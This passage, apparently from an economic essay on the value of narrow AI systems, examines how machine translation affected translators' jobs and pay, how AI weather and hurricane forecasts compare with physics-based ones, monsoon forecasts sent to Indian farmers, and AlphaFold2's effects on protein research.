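The study also found lower demand for workers who know foreign languages. This held for all five languages it covered: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. According to Frey, the declines were milder in information technology and engineering, perhaps because those jobs involve more complicated conversations.

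### Why earlier studies found no displacement

*Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023), an earlier study for the OECD, seems to contradict these results. It used online job advertisements from 2015 to 2019 to track demand for language professionals in ten countries. Its main finding was that translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements, but that employers increasingly wanted language professionals with AI skills, according to Lightcast, which supplied the data (*AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, 2023).

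The two findings are compatible. The number of translator jobs can rise because companies trade more or a country has more immigrants, but by less than it would have without machine translation. A comparison between places could then reveal quite a lot of displacement that a count of job advertisements would not show.

Job advertisements also miss much freelance work, where the effect may appear first. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studied a large online labour market when Google switched to neural translation in 2016 and 2017, midway through the period the OECD study covered. Using difference-in-differences, it found that the switch reduced the number of human translation jobs, both across the market and for individual translators.

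In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that the mass loss of translator jobs some people had predicted had not happened. But the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that the number of American translators has fallen markedly over the past five years, and that their share of all jobs is almost 20% below its peak. These figures exclude freelancers. On major online marketplaces, the number of new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT launched.

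The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also reportedly cut its translators and interpreters from 200 to 50. But on its *Language Services* page, the IMF still invites experienced linguists to apply for freelance and short-term contracts. If contractors have taken over some of the work, the IMF's use of human translation has fallen less than its staff numbers have.

### Pay and post-editing

Translators' work has changed in a way that employment figures don't measure. Many agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. They run the text through a machine and pay a translator to correct the result, a practice called post-editing. Post-editing is the dominant way of producing translations, according to a 2024 industry report cited in Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?*

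Post-editing pays less than translation for the same amount of text. A Czech subtitle translator told the Financial Times that one large agency had offered $5 per minute of video, but paid $1.50 after it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

Agencies expect post-editors to work much faster, but careful checking can be slow because the translator has to read the original and the machine's version side by side. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse the work and that less skilled people are taking it. Some companies have started to skip the human check.

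The Financial Times reports that typical pay for American translators is now consistently below the average for all workers. Slator, using official figures, reports that the median translator or interpreter earned $59,940 in 2024, about 20% more than the median worker. Both can be true because a small number of very high earners raise the average for all workers well above the median. The official figures exclude self-employed translators and interpreters, who held nearly a third of the jobs in 2023 and are probably more exposed to cuts in agency rates.

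Slator reports an official forecast from April 2025 that translator and interpreter jobs would grow by 2% between 2023 and 2033. The forecast was based on the view that computers couldn't yet match human translators in most cases. The recent fall in employment makes even that growth look optimistic.

Translators in Quebec report similar changes. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025. Loss of work was common, and most respondents said their work was shifting toward post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking about it, 52.8% were not and 17.8% were undecided. But 44% of respondents had mixed feelings about AI in translation, and among the rest, more felt positive than negative.

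Only 18% of the association's members started the survey, and 175 people finished it. The people most affected may have been the most eager to answer, but anyone who had already left the association couldn't. Most respondents translate from English to French, a pair that AI handles relatively well, so translators of less common languages may face less pressure.

### Value created and value transferred

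When an agency saves money on translation, part of the saving is new value and part is income that a translator has lost. The subtitle rates show how to separate them. A 40-minute episode would have cost the agency $200 at the old rate and costs $60 at the new one, a saving of $140. Suppose that translating from scratch takes eight hours, that post-editing takes four, and that the translator could earn $12 an hour doing something else:

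| | From scratch | Post-editing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's cost | $200 | $60 | $140 gain for the agency |
| What the translator could earn elsewhere in the same time | $96 | $48 | |
| Translator's gain from taking the job | $104 | $12 | $92 loss for the translator |

The agency gains $140 and the translator loses $92, so the technology creates $48 of value, which is what the four hours saved are worth in other work. The other $92 of the agency's gain is a transfer from the translator to the agency, or to its client if the agency lowers its prices.

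The result depends heavily on how long post-editing takes. If it takes six hours, the time saved is worth only $24, and the translator would earn more than the $60 fee by working elsewhere. This may be why some experienced translators refuse the work. The calculation also assumes that the subtitles are equally good. If they are worse, the loss to viewers reduces the $48 and could cancel it.

Cheaper translation creates more value when it leads to translations that nobody would have bought before. Suppose a broadcaster would pay at most $100 to subtitle an old documentary. At $200, the documentary isn't translated. At $60, the broadcaster gains $40, the translator gains $12, and no other translator loses work. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported in 2023 that a machine draft checked by a human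 was about 40% cheaper than ordinary translation, and that clients were having more documents translated.

The eBay titles are an extreme case because no company would pay people to translate every search and every matching title, and no person could do it before the page loads. Better translation on eBay therefore took very little work from translators, though it did take some sales from other shops.

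Translators' lost wages are a poor measure of machine translation's value. At the 2024 median wage, Frey's 28,000 missing jobs would have paid about $1.7 billion a year. But most of the people who would have held those jobs presumably found other work, so their loss is the difference in pay and job satisfaction. The benefit to everyone else could be much larger than $1.7 billion, because Google Translate is free and much of its use replaces no paid work. Neither the eBay study nor the employment studies estimate that benefit.

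### When a general model takes over the task

eBay's system and the early versions of Google Translate were clearly narrow, because translation was all they did. General language models now compete with them for the same work. The two are already hard to separate in the data. Bowker and Rodrigues defined "AI-based translation tools" to include both neural translation systems and generative AI, and most of their questions didn't distinguish between them. The fall in online translation projects after ChatGPT's launch may also owe something to older tools that kept improving.

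This makes it harder to count translation as evidence for the value of narrow systems. The gain from eBay's 2014 upgrade counts, but a chatbot's translation in 2026 doesn't, even if the customer sees no difference. The chatbot still isn't planning when it translates on request, so translation remains an example of AI that is valuable without being an agent.

The counterfactual value of a narrow system also falls when a general model can do the same job. Suppose a company gains $1 million a year from a specialised translation system, compared with having no translation. A general model then becomes available that would provide $1.1 million a year at the same cost. Switching to the general model would add only $100,000 a year, but the specialised system now adds nothing to what the company could get without it. Adding the $1 million to the $1.1 million would count most of the benefit twice.

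When general models absorb demand for translation, this also affects the incentive to build agents, because developers build most agents on general models. Customers who pay for a general model to translate their documents help fund a model that agents could use, even if none of them wants an agent. If they had stayed with a narrow translation product, their money would have funded a system that can't do much else.

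General models won't necessarily take over all translation. In 2014 eBay replaced a general-purpose translation system with one it had trained partly on its own data, and the more specialised system did better. eBay also needed each translation within milliseconds. A small specialised system may still be cheaper for a website that translates millions of short titles, even if a general model translates novels better.

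## Weather forecasting

The leading AI weather models are still narrow systems that learn from weather data and predict only the weather, whereas general language models now compete with specialised translation systems. Physics-based forecasts were already good, so AI weather models have a higher baseline to beat than many narrow systems do. The counterfactual value of an AI forecast is therefore the gain from a somewhat better or cheaper forecast, which depends on what people do differently because of it.

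### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period, which requires a supercomputer if the grid is fine and covers the whole globe. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

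*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes AIFS, the machine-learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries. ECMWF trained AIFS mainly on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. Observations from those years have gaps, so ECMWF combined them with a physics-based model to get a complete record of temperature, wind, humidity and other conditions at many heights.

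AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours ago. It then uses that prediction as an input for the next six-hour step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps, so small errors can build up. To limit this, a second stage of training feeds the network its own predictions for up to 12 steps in a row. Training takes about three days, after which a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

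AIFS needs a complete picture of the present atmosphere to start a forecast, and it can't produce one itself. According to ECMWF (2025), it uses the same starting state as the physics-based model. That state combines an earlier short-term forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, ships, buoys and weather stations. AIFS therefore replaces only part of the older system and depends on the rest for its starting state and most of its training data.

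Learned models also have weaknesses. The basic version of AIFS smooths out extremes because it is trained to minimise squared errors. Suppose a storm will bring 40-knot winds to one of two towns and calm to the other, with equal chances. A forecast of 40 knots for one town and calm for the other is perfect half the time and wrong by 40 knots in both towns the other half, so its squared errors add up to 1,600 on average (half of 40² + 40²). A forecast of 20 knots for both towns is always wrong by 20 knots in each, so its squared errors add up to 800 (20² + 20²). Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither town will have 20-knot winds.

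An early version of AIFS forecast negative amounts of rain in some places, because nothing in the network prevented it. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative amounts into zero. This also made the model better at distinguishing wet days from dry ones, since the network no longer had to produce exactly zero to forecast a dry day.

### AI and physics-based forecasts compared

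ECMWF began using AIFS operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% for this version too, including for surface temperature.

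The 20% improvement is the best result among many measures, so the typical gain is smaller. The energy figure excludes training the model and preparing each forecast's starting state. ECMWF also still runs its physics-based model, so its electricity bill hasn't fallen by anything like a factor of 1,000. The main benefit of lower energy use per forecast is that people can make many more forecasts.

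Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested near-ground wind forecasts from the AIFS and physics-based ensembles against measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations between September and November 2025. The raw physics-based forecasts were better at every range from one to 15 days, by about 4% on a score that covers the whole ensemble. AIFS's coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, may explain the difference.

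Both sets of raw forecasts did worse than a simple baseline made from each station's 50 most recent measurements. A forecast for a grid point can easily miss the effect of a nearby hill, for example. Kocsis and Baran then corrected the forecasts statistically, using the errors of the previous 60 days. After this correction, both ensembles beat the baseline up to 11 days ahead, and the physics-based model kept a clear lead only for roughly the first four days. Someone who already makes such corrections would lose little by using either model.

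An earlier evaluation by AIFS's developers found that its wind forecasts were better than the physics-based model's in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. The two studies used different stations and months, and ECMWF has since upgraded both models, so it is still unclear which forecasts wind better.

### Hurricanes

Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, so global models have been best at predicting its path. Its strength seems to depend more on small-scale processes near the centre, and forecasters have relied on detailed regional models to predict it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicts both path and strength. The model was trained on global weather data and a table of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it predicts each storm's position, size and strongest winds together with the weather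 around it.

The AI model was tested on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, which were not in its training data. Its average error in predicting a cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the AI model gives roughly 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots (7 km/h) more accurate than those of a leading regional model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates these gains with about a decade of earlier progress.

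The US National Hurricane Center averages several models, so a new model's value to its forecasts depends on how much it improves the average. Alet and colleagues found that adding their model reduced errors in the predicted path of a storm by 28% on average, but errors in its predicted strength by only 6%. The conventional models still contributed a lot to the forecasts of strength.

In the 2026 season, DeepMind's model again outperformed on storm paths but not on strength. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to September 6, the model's path errors five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts, while the two were about equal on strength. In October, the model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head toward the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed toward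 Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's blend of models did better on the storm's strength.

The center's forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions but still had larger errors for storm paths, partly because they change the official forecast gradually, even when that makes it less accurate. Lowry notes that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, were the most accurate overall but changed sharply at first. A county can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation within a day, so a steadier forecast may be more useful even if its average error is larger.

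AIFS is much worse than DeepMind's model at predicting a storm's strength. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that AIFS underestimated the strongest winds in 2025 by almost 29 knots on average. They trained a second, smaller system to predict AIFS's errors, which cut the average underestimate to about 2 knots and the typical error by two-thirds.

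Another approach uses AIFS to guide the large-scale winds in the physics-based model, which then computes the smaller-scale details. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) reports that this improved forecasts of storm paths and kept the physics-based model's more realistic wind speeds.

### The cost-loss rule

A more accurate forecast is worth money only if it changes what someone does. The standard way to calculate its value is the cost-loss rule. If protecting against bad weather costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is above *C* ÷ *L*, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost.

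For example, a builder can secure a crane before a possible storm for $20,000. If the storm hits an unsecured crane, the damage will be $100,000. The builder should therefore secure it whenever the chance of the storm is above 20%. If the builder knows only that such storms arrive 30% of the time, the best policy is to secure the crane every time, at a cost of $20,000. With a perfect forecast, the builder would secure it only in the 30% of cases when the storm comes, at an average cost of $6,000. The perfect forecast is therefore worth $14,000 per event.

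Real forecasts are worth less. Suppose an old forecast gives a 90% chance of a storm a quarter of the time and a 10% chance otherwise, while a new one gives 80% a third of the time and 5% otherwise. Both are right about the odds, and both average out to 30%. The builder secures the crane when the forecast is high and takes the risk when it is low:

| Information | Average cost of protection | Average damage | Total | Saving |
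|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 30% average | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | – |
| Old forecast | $5,000 | $7,500 | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| New forecast | $6,667 | $3,333 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Perfect forecast | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $14,000 |

The new forecast saves the builder $10,000 compared with having no forecast, but its counterfactual value is only $2,500 because the builder already had the old one. A neighbour who could secure a crane for $3,000 would gain nothing from either forecast. The neighbour's threshold for securing it is 3%, and neither forecast ever gives a probability that low, so the neighbour would always secure the crane, with or without a forecast.

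Alet and colleagues used this method to compare hurricane forecasts, measuring each forecast's saving as a share of what a perfect one would save. DeepMind's model did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at every cost-to-loss ratio they tested. They also found that 1,000 forecasts per storm were worth more than 50, especially to users for whom protection is very cheap relative to the loss. With 50 forecasts, the smallest nonzero chance a simple count can give is 2%, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 0.1%. Running 1,000 forecasts is practical because each one takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

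### What better hurricane forecasts have been worth

The cost-loss rule gives the value of a forecast to someone who uses it well. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) examined what forecasts are worth in practice, using every hurricane that hit the United States between 2005 and 2022. It found that forecasts led people to spend more on protection, and that damage was significantly higher when forecasts had underestimated a storm.

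NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* estimates that improvements in forecasting since 2007, when the US government started a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, have cut the total costs of hurricanes by 19%, or an average of $2 billion per hurricane. That is far more than the annual budget for all federal weather forecasting. A chart in the paper shows errors in wind speed forecasts mostly between 13 and 20 mph before 2007, and between 9 and 13 mph from 2013 on.

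The dollar figure has changed a lot between versions. In December 2023, Molina and Rudik put it at $5 billion per hurricane, with the same 19% reduction. That version covered only major hurricanes, and the later one's inclusion of weaker storms may explain much of the difference.

Almost none of this value came from AI models like DeepMind's, since the data end in 2022 and the center started using DeepMind's model in 2025. If the model is worth a decade of progress, it might be worth another $2 billion or so per hurricane, provided that the next improvement is worth as much as the last one and official forecasts improve as much as the model does. The 6% reduction in errors for storm strength suggests that the gain for wind damage could be much smaller. Even $200 million per hurricane would still be a lot for a model that is so cheap to run.

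### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who depend on rain have to decide what to plant, and when, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Seeds planted after an early shower may die if a dry spell follows, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the start of continuous rain to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that designed the messages and tested them with farmers, says the forecasts went out weekly by text message.

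The researchers behind the forecasts first tested which models were good enough. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model with Indian rain-gauge records. In the main monsoon region, most models predicted the local start of the rains up to 15 days ahead with an error about two days smaller than if the historical average date had been used. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average date. Recent years provided few test cases because the monsoon starts only once a year. The researchers therefore also ran the models on the years from 1965 to 1978, before most of the models' training data begin, which is much easier to do when a forecast takes minutes.

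The historical average is a weak baseline because farmers also know whether the rains have started. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a better baseline that accounts for this. In one region, the rains start in the week after June 26 in about 9% of years. If they haven't started by June 26, the chance that they will start in the next week rises to 42%, since most of the other possible dates have passed. A forecast of 30% would then be worse than what a sensible farmer already expected, even though it is well above 9%.

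At longer ranges, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat this baseline, so Aitken and colleagues combined it with AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that is part physics and part neural network, instead of sending out the models' raw forecasts. They gave each source more weight at the ranges where it had been more reliable. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the rains started that week, 0 if they didn't). One week ahead, the combined forecast was about 25% better than the historical average but only about 15% better than the improved baseline. The advantage shrank at longer ranges but persisted up to four weeks ahead.

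The messages gave probabilities instead of telling farmers when to plant, because farmers face different costs and losses. A 30% chance that early rain will stop again may be too risky for a family that lives entirely off its crops, but acceptable to one with a member who works in town.

The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the AI forecasts because it reached southern India early, on about May 24, and then stopped moving north for almost three weeks. The AI forecasts predicted the pause. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), no other forecast had warned farmers of it. This was an impressive success, though in only one season.

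### The trial in 250 villages

The best evidence that Indian farmers benefit from monsoon forecasts comes from a randomised trial by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, they randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into three groups. Households in 100 villages got a forecast, those in another 100 got nothing, and those in the remaining 50 got insurance against bad weather.

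The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, about 40 days before the monsoon. It predicted an average start date, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one. The researchers had asked farmers what they expected beforehand, so they could measure the effects separately:

| Outcome | Monsoon later than the farmer expected | Monsoon earlier than the farmer expected |
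|---|---|---|
| Land under cultivation | −22% | +21% |
| Non-farm business activity | +42% | −35% |
| Farm profit, without flooded farms | −$341 | +$493 |

Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast didn't change how much they planted, as one would expect if the information itself caused the changes. The effects on business and profit are much less certain than those on land. Severe floods hit the area that year, and profits match the changes in planting only when the researchers exclude flooded farms.

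Farmers who received bad news earned lower profits, but the forecast may not have harmed them. They put less into their crops and more into other work, which may have suited them better. Aitken and colleagues point out that a cautious farmer can reasonably give up some expected profit to reduce the risk of disaster. Broader measures of welfare are therefore more informative than profit. A welfare index rose slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, and food consumption rose by 7%, or about 90 cents per person per month.

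The trial used a different, earlier forecast rather than the AI forecasts. Researchers gave it to a few hundred households they were surveying, whereas the ministry sent the AI forecasts to millions of people by text message. The value of the AI programme is therefore inferred from evidence that farmers respond to good forecasts and that the AI forecasts were good. The inference is reasonable, but farmers may be less likely to act on a text message than on a visit from a researcher. The AI forecasts also came at most four weeks ahead, which left farmers less time to change plans than the trial's 40 days.

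### The claim of $100 per dollar

The economist Michael Kremer, who helped lead the work on the AI forecasts, said that sending them out was "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested". This estimate is a projection, since the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth published it while still planning surveys of how many farmers had read the messages and acted on them. The Innovation Commission discloses that Kremer also co-founded Precision Development and sits on its board.

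The programme's low cost makes the projection more plausible. The Innovation Commission estimates that it cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million for all 38 million. A return of $100 per dollar therefore requires an average gain of only $2.70 per farmer. The commission's review found four randomised trials, with estimated gains from weather information of between $5 and $141 per farmer. Kremer's figure would hold if a little over half of the farmers gained $5 each, or if about 2% gained $141 each.

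But some of those trials also gave farmers market prices or farming advice, which may have produced part of the gain. Of six trials that looked at behaviour, only one found no change. It took place in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where farmers received forecasts by text message, as in the ministry's programme. They got up to a hundred messages a month, most of which were probably easy to ignore. The ministry sent far fewer messages about the monsoon and tested the wording first, so its results may be better.

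### Large benefits, little revenue

Even if Kremer's figure is right, a company couldn't have earned much of that money. The Innovation Commission explains that one farmer can use a forecast without leaving any less of it for others, and that farmers share forecasts. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who received the messages in 2025, passed them on to others in his area. Few people will pay the full value of something they can get free from a neighbour, so governments and charities fund most of this work. Some companies sell forecasts to businesses, but Google DeepMind has made its hurricane models free for anyone to use.

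Weather forecasting is one of the clearest cases of narrow, non-agentic systems doing a lot of good at very low cost. But developers can charge for very little of that good, so the case is weak evidence against the incentives premise.

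## Protein structure prediction

Google DeepMind also gives away AlphaFold2, a narrow system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. AlphaFold2's value is harder to estimate than that of a hurricane forecast, because a protein's shape is an input to research that may take more than a decade to help a patient.

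### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Most drugs work by binding to a protein and changing its activity, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design drugs.

Laboratories can find the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply by reading it from DNA, but determining the protein's shape is expensive. In x-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire x-rays at it and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) says that solving one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. RCSB PDB (2016), the American arm of the Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit their structures,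 gave a range of $50,000 to over $250,000. Biologists therefore know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have solved fewer than 0.1% of their structures.

A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Even at 10¹³ shapes per second, checking them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

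Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a contest held every two years, using structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts close enough to the right place, and the judges consider a score of 90 as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

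### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 relies heavily on evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and the differences contain clues about its shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and there is room for only one large one. A mutation that puts a large amino acid at position 12 will usually damage the protein unless position 80 has a small one. The surviving versions might look like this:

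| Species | Position 12 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Small | Large |
| Chicken | Small | Large |
| Frog | Large | Small |
| Trout | Large | Small |

If hundreds of relatives show the same pattern, the two positions are probably close together in the folded protein, even though they are far apart along the chain.

The system first searches databases for related proteins and aligns their sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how a neural network then processes this alignment together with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network uses each to update the other, so information about one pair can help determine the position of others.

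The second stage turns these tables into a shape. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review of the field, explains that the system represents each amino acid as a triangle of three atoms, which the network has learned to move and rotate into place. The system also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

AlphaFold2 learned from protein structures that experimenters had already solved, much as AI weather models learned from records that physics-based models helped to make. But it is almost as accurate when no structure similar to the one it is predicting has been solved. It is also clearly non-agentic, since it only predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

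In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later it had released more than 200 million. Anyone can download them for free.

### Experimenters carried on

AlphaFold2's free predictions don't seem to have replaced experiments that cost $100,000 each. Hill and Stein studied 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found that the rate of new structures hardly changed after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. Researchers weren't just finishing old projects, since over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. The leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

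Experimenters might instead have moved to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. But its average confidence in the proteins they solved fell by only about one point, which is very little when the standard deviation is over ten. (Hill and Stein cite a study by Jerry Qian that did find a shift away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes.)

One reason to keep doing experiments is that predictions do not fully replace them. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed very confidently were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a chemist may need its shape with a drug attached. Structural biologists may also prefer to continue the work they trained for, even when another experiment adds little.

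AlphaFold2 changed how researchers work out protein structures from x-ray patterns. The easiest way to interpret a pattern is to start with the structure of a similar protein as a template. Before AlphaFold2, researchers used templates for just under half of the crystal structures of proteins with no close relative whose structure was known. That share then rose by 21 percentage points, because a prediction can serve as the template. By early 2024, more than half of the templates used for these proteins were AlphaFold predictions, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

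So AlphaFold2 has made some difficult experiments easier without noticeably increasing the total number of structures solved.

### Research on newly predicted proteins

Many more biologists use protein structures than solve them. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction helped the team guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise the egg, and their experiments supported the idea.

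Hill and Stein tested whether such cases amount to a measurable overall effect, using a difference-in-differences comparison of 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database of proteins that biologists consider especially relevant. About 8% of these proteins already had an experimental structure in July 2021, so AlphaFold2's predictions added little new information about them but a lot about the other 92%. If AlphaFold2 helped, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown relative to research on the solved ones.

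The solved proteins had about 15 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. Before 2021 the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards they diverged:

| Outcome | Change for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones, from 2022 |
|---|---|
| All papers linked to a protein | +16% |
| Papers divided equally among the proteins they cover | +22% |
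| Papers linked to only one protein | +25% |
| Early drug tests | +2%, not distinguishable from zero |

The counts exclude papers that only report a structure. The gap in basic research widened over time and reached 35 to 40% in 2024. It was smaller, averaging 7 to 17%, when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a roughly similar protein had a solved structure.

These percentages don't show that the total amount of research grew. On the second measure, the number of recorded papers fell by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones, and the 22% is the ratio between the two (roughly 0.74 ÷ 0.61). Most of the fall is probably a delay in the data, because SwissProt's curators take time to read and add new papers. But the comparison can't distinguish new research from research that moved between the groups. If each group had 100 papers and biologists switched 10 of them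 from solved proteins to unsolved ones, the unsolved group would be 22% ahead (110 papers to 90) with no change in the total.

A shift in attention could still be valuable, since biologists have long concentrated on a small number of familiar proteins. It is less certain how much of the shift AlphaFold2 caused. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on solved ones, which supports Hill and Stein's explanation. However, only about 2% of the papers cited it, a small share to explain a gap of 35 to 40%. Hill and Stein suggest that many researchers use the predictions without citing them. This is plausible because the predictions are easy to look up, but something else may also have drawn attention to the unsolved proteins.

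### No visible rise in early drug research

An early step in developing a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and found no detectable shift in testing toward proteins that had lacked a known structure.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Drug research could therefore have shifted as much as basic research did. ChEMBL also takes most of its data from published papers, while drug companies keep many of their tests secret.

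If there really was no shift, Hill and Stein doubt it was because experimenters had already solved most of the proteins worth targeting. An American government programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein think it more likely that a protein's structure isn't enough to get drug research started. Before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which comes from slow experiments on cells and animals. Papers linking unsolved proteins to disease did increase in relative terms, so drug research may follow.

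### Why users of AlphaFold2 solve more structures

Another study seems to contradict the finding that experimental work hardly changed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who cited AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, carried out the study with support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods and conclusions. They found that users submitted more structures, including more novel ones, meaning the first structure of a given protein:

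| Outcome | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| All structures submitted | +45% | +27% |
| Novel structures submitted | +49% | +44% |

The study counted people as users from the first time they cited AlphaFold2. It matched them with similar researchers by location, field and publication record, then compared how each group's output changed.

Matching researchers on their past can't remove differences in what they were about to do. A biologist who is starting on a difficult new protein has a good reason to use AlphaFold2, and might well have solved its structure without it. A paper that reports a new structure is also a natural place to cite AlphaFold2 for the first time. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson respond that researchers who took up other new methods mostly showed no such increase, so the result can't be explained just by productive people liking new tools. That is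 a fair point, but AlphaFold2 is especially useful for solving structures, so its users may have been more likely than users of other methods to have a structure project under way. The two researchers accept that they haven't isolated a causal effect.

Even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole 45% increase among its users, the effect might be hard to see in the field's total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, linked 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2, so about 20 of every 100 structures came from users. Without a 45% boost, those users would have solved about 14, and the total would have been 94 instead of 100. Hill and Stein could easily have missed an increase of under 7% in quarterly figures that fluctuate. They describe the rate after AlphaFold2 as indistinguishable from the earlier one, or slightly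 higher.

The mix of structures that researchers solve can also change while the total stays the same. Sun and colleagues measured the share of experimental work that went to novel proteins, defined as those unlike any previously solved. This share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold2 and proteins that it predicts confidently, which makes it less likely that the decline levelled off by itself.

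Together, the three studies suggest that AlphaFold2 led some experimenters to study less familiar proteins and probably helped them solve a few more structures. They don't support the claim that it made structural biology 40% more productive. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) encourages that reading with its statement that the study suggests users "see an increase of over 40%" in novel structures, but it doesn't mention that researchers chose for themselves whether to use AlphaFold2.

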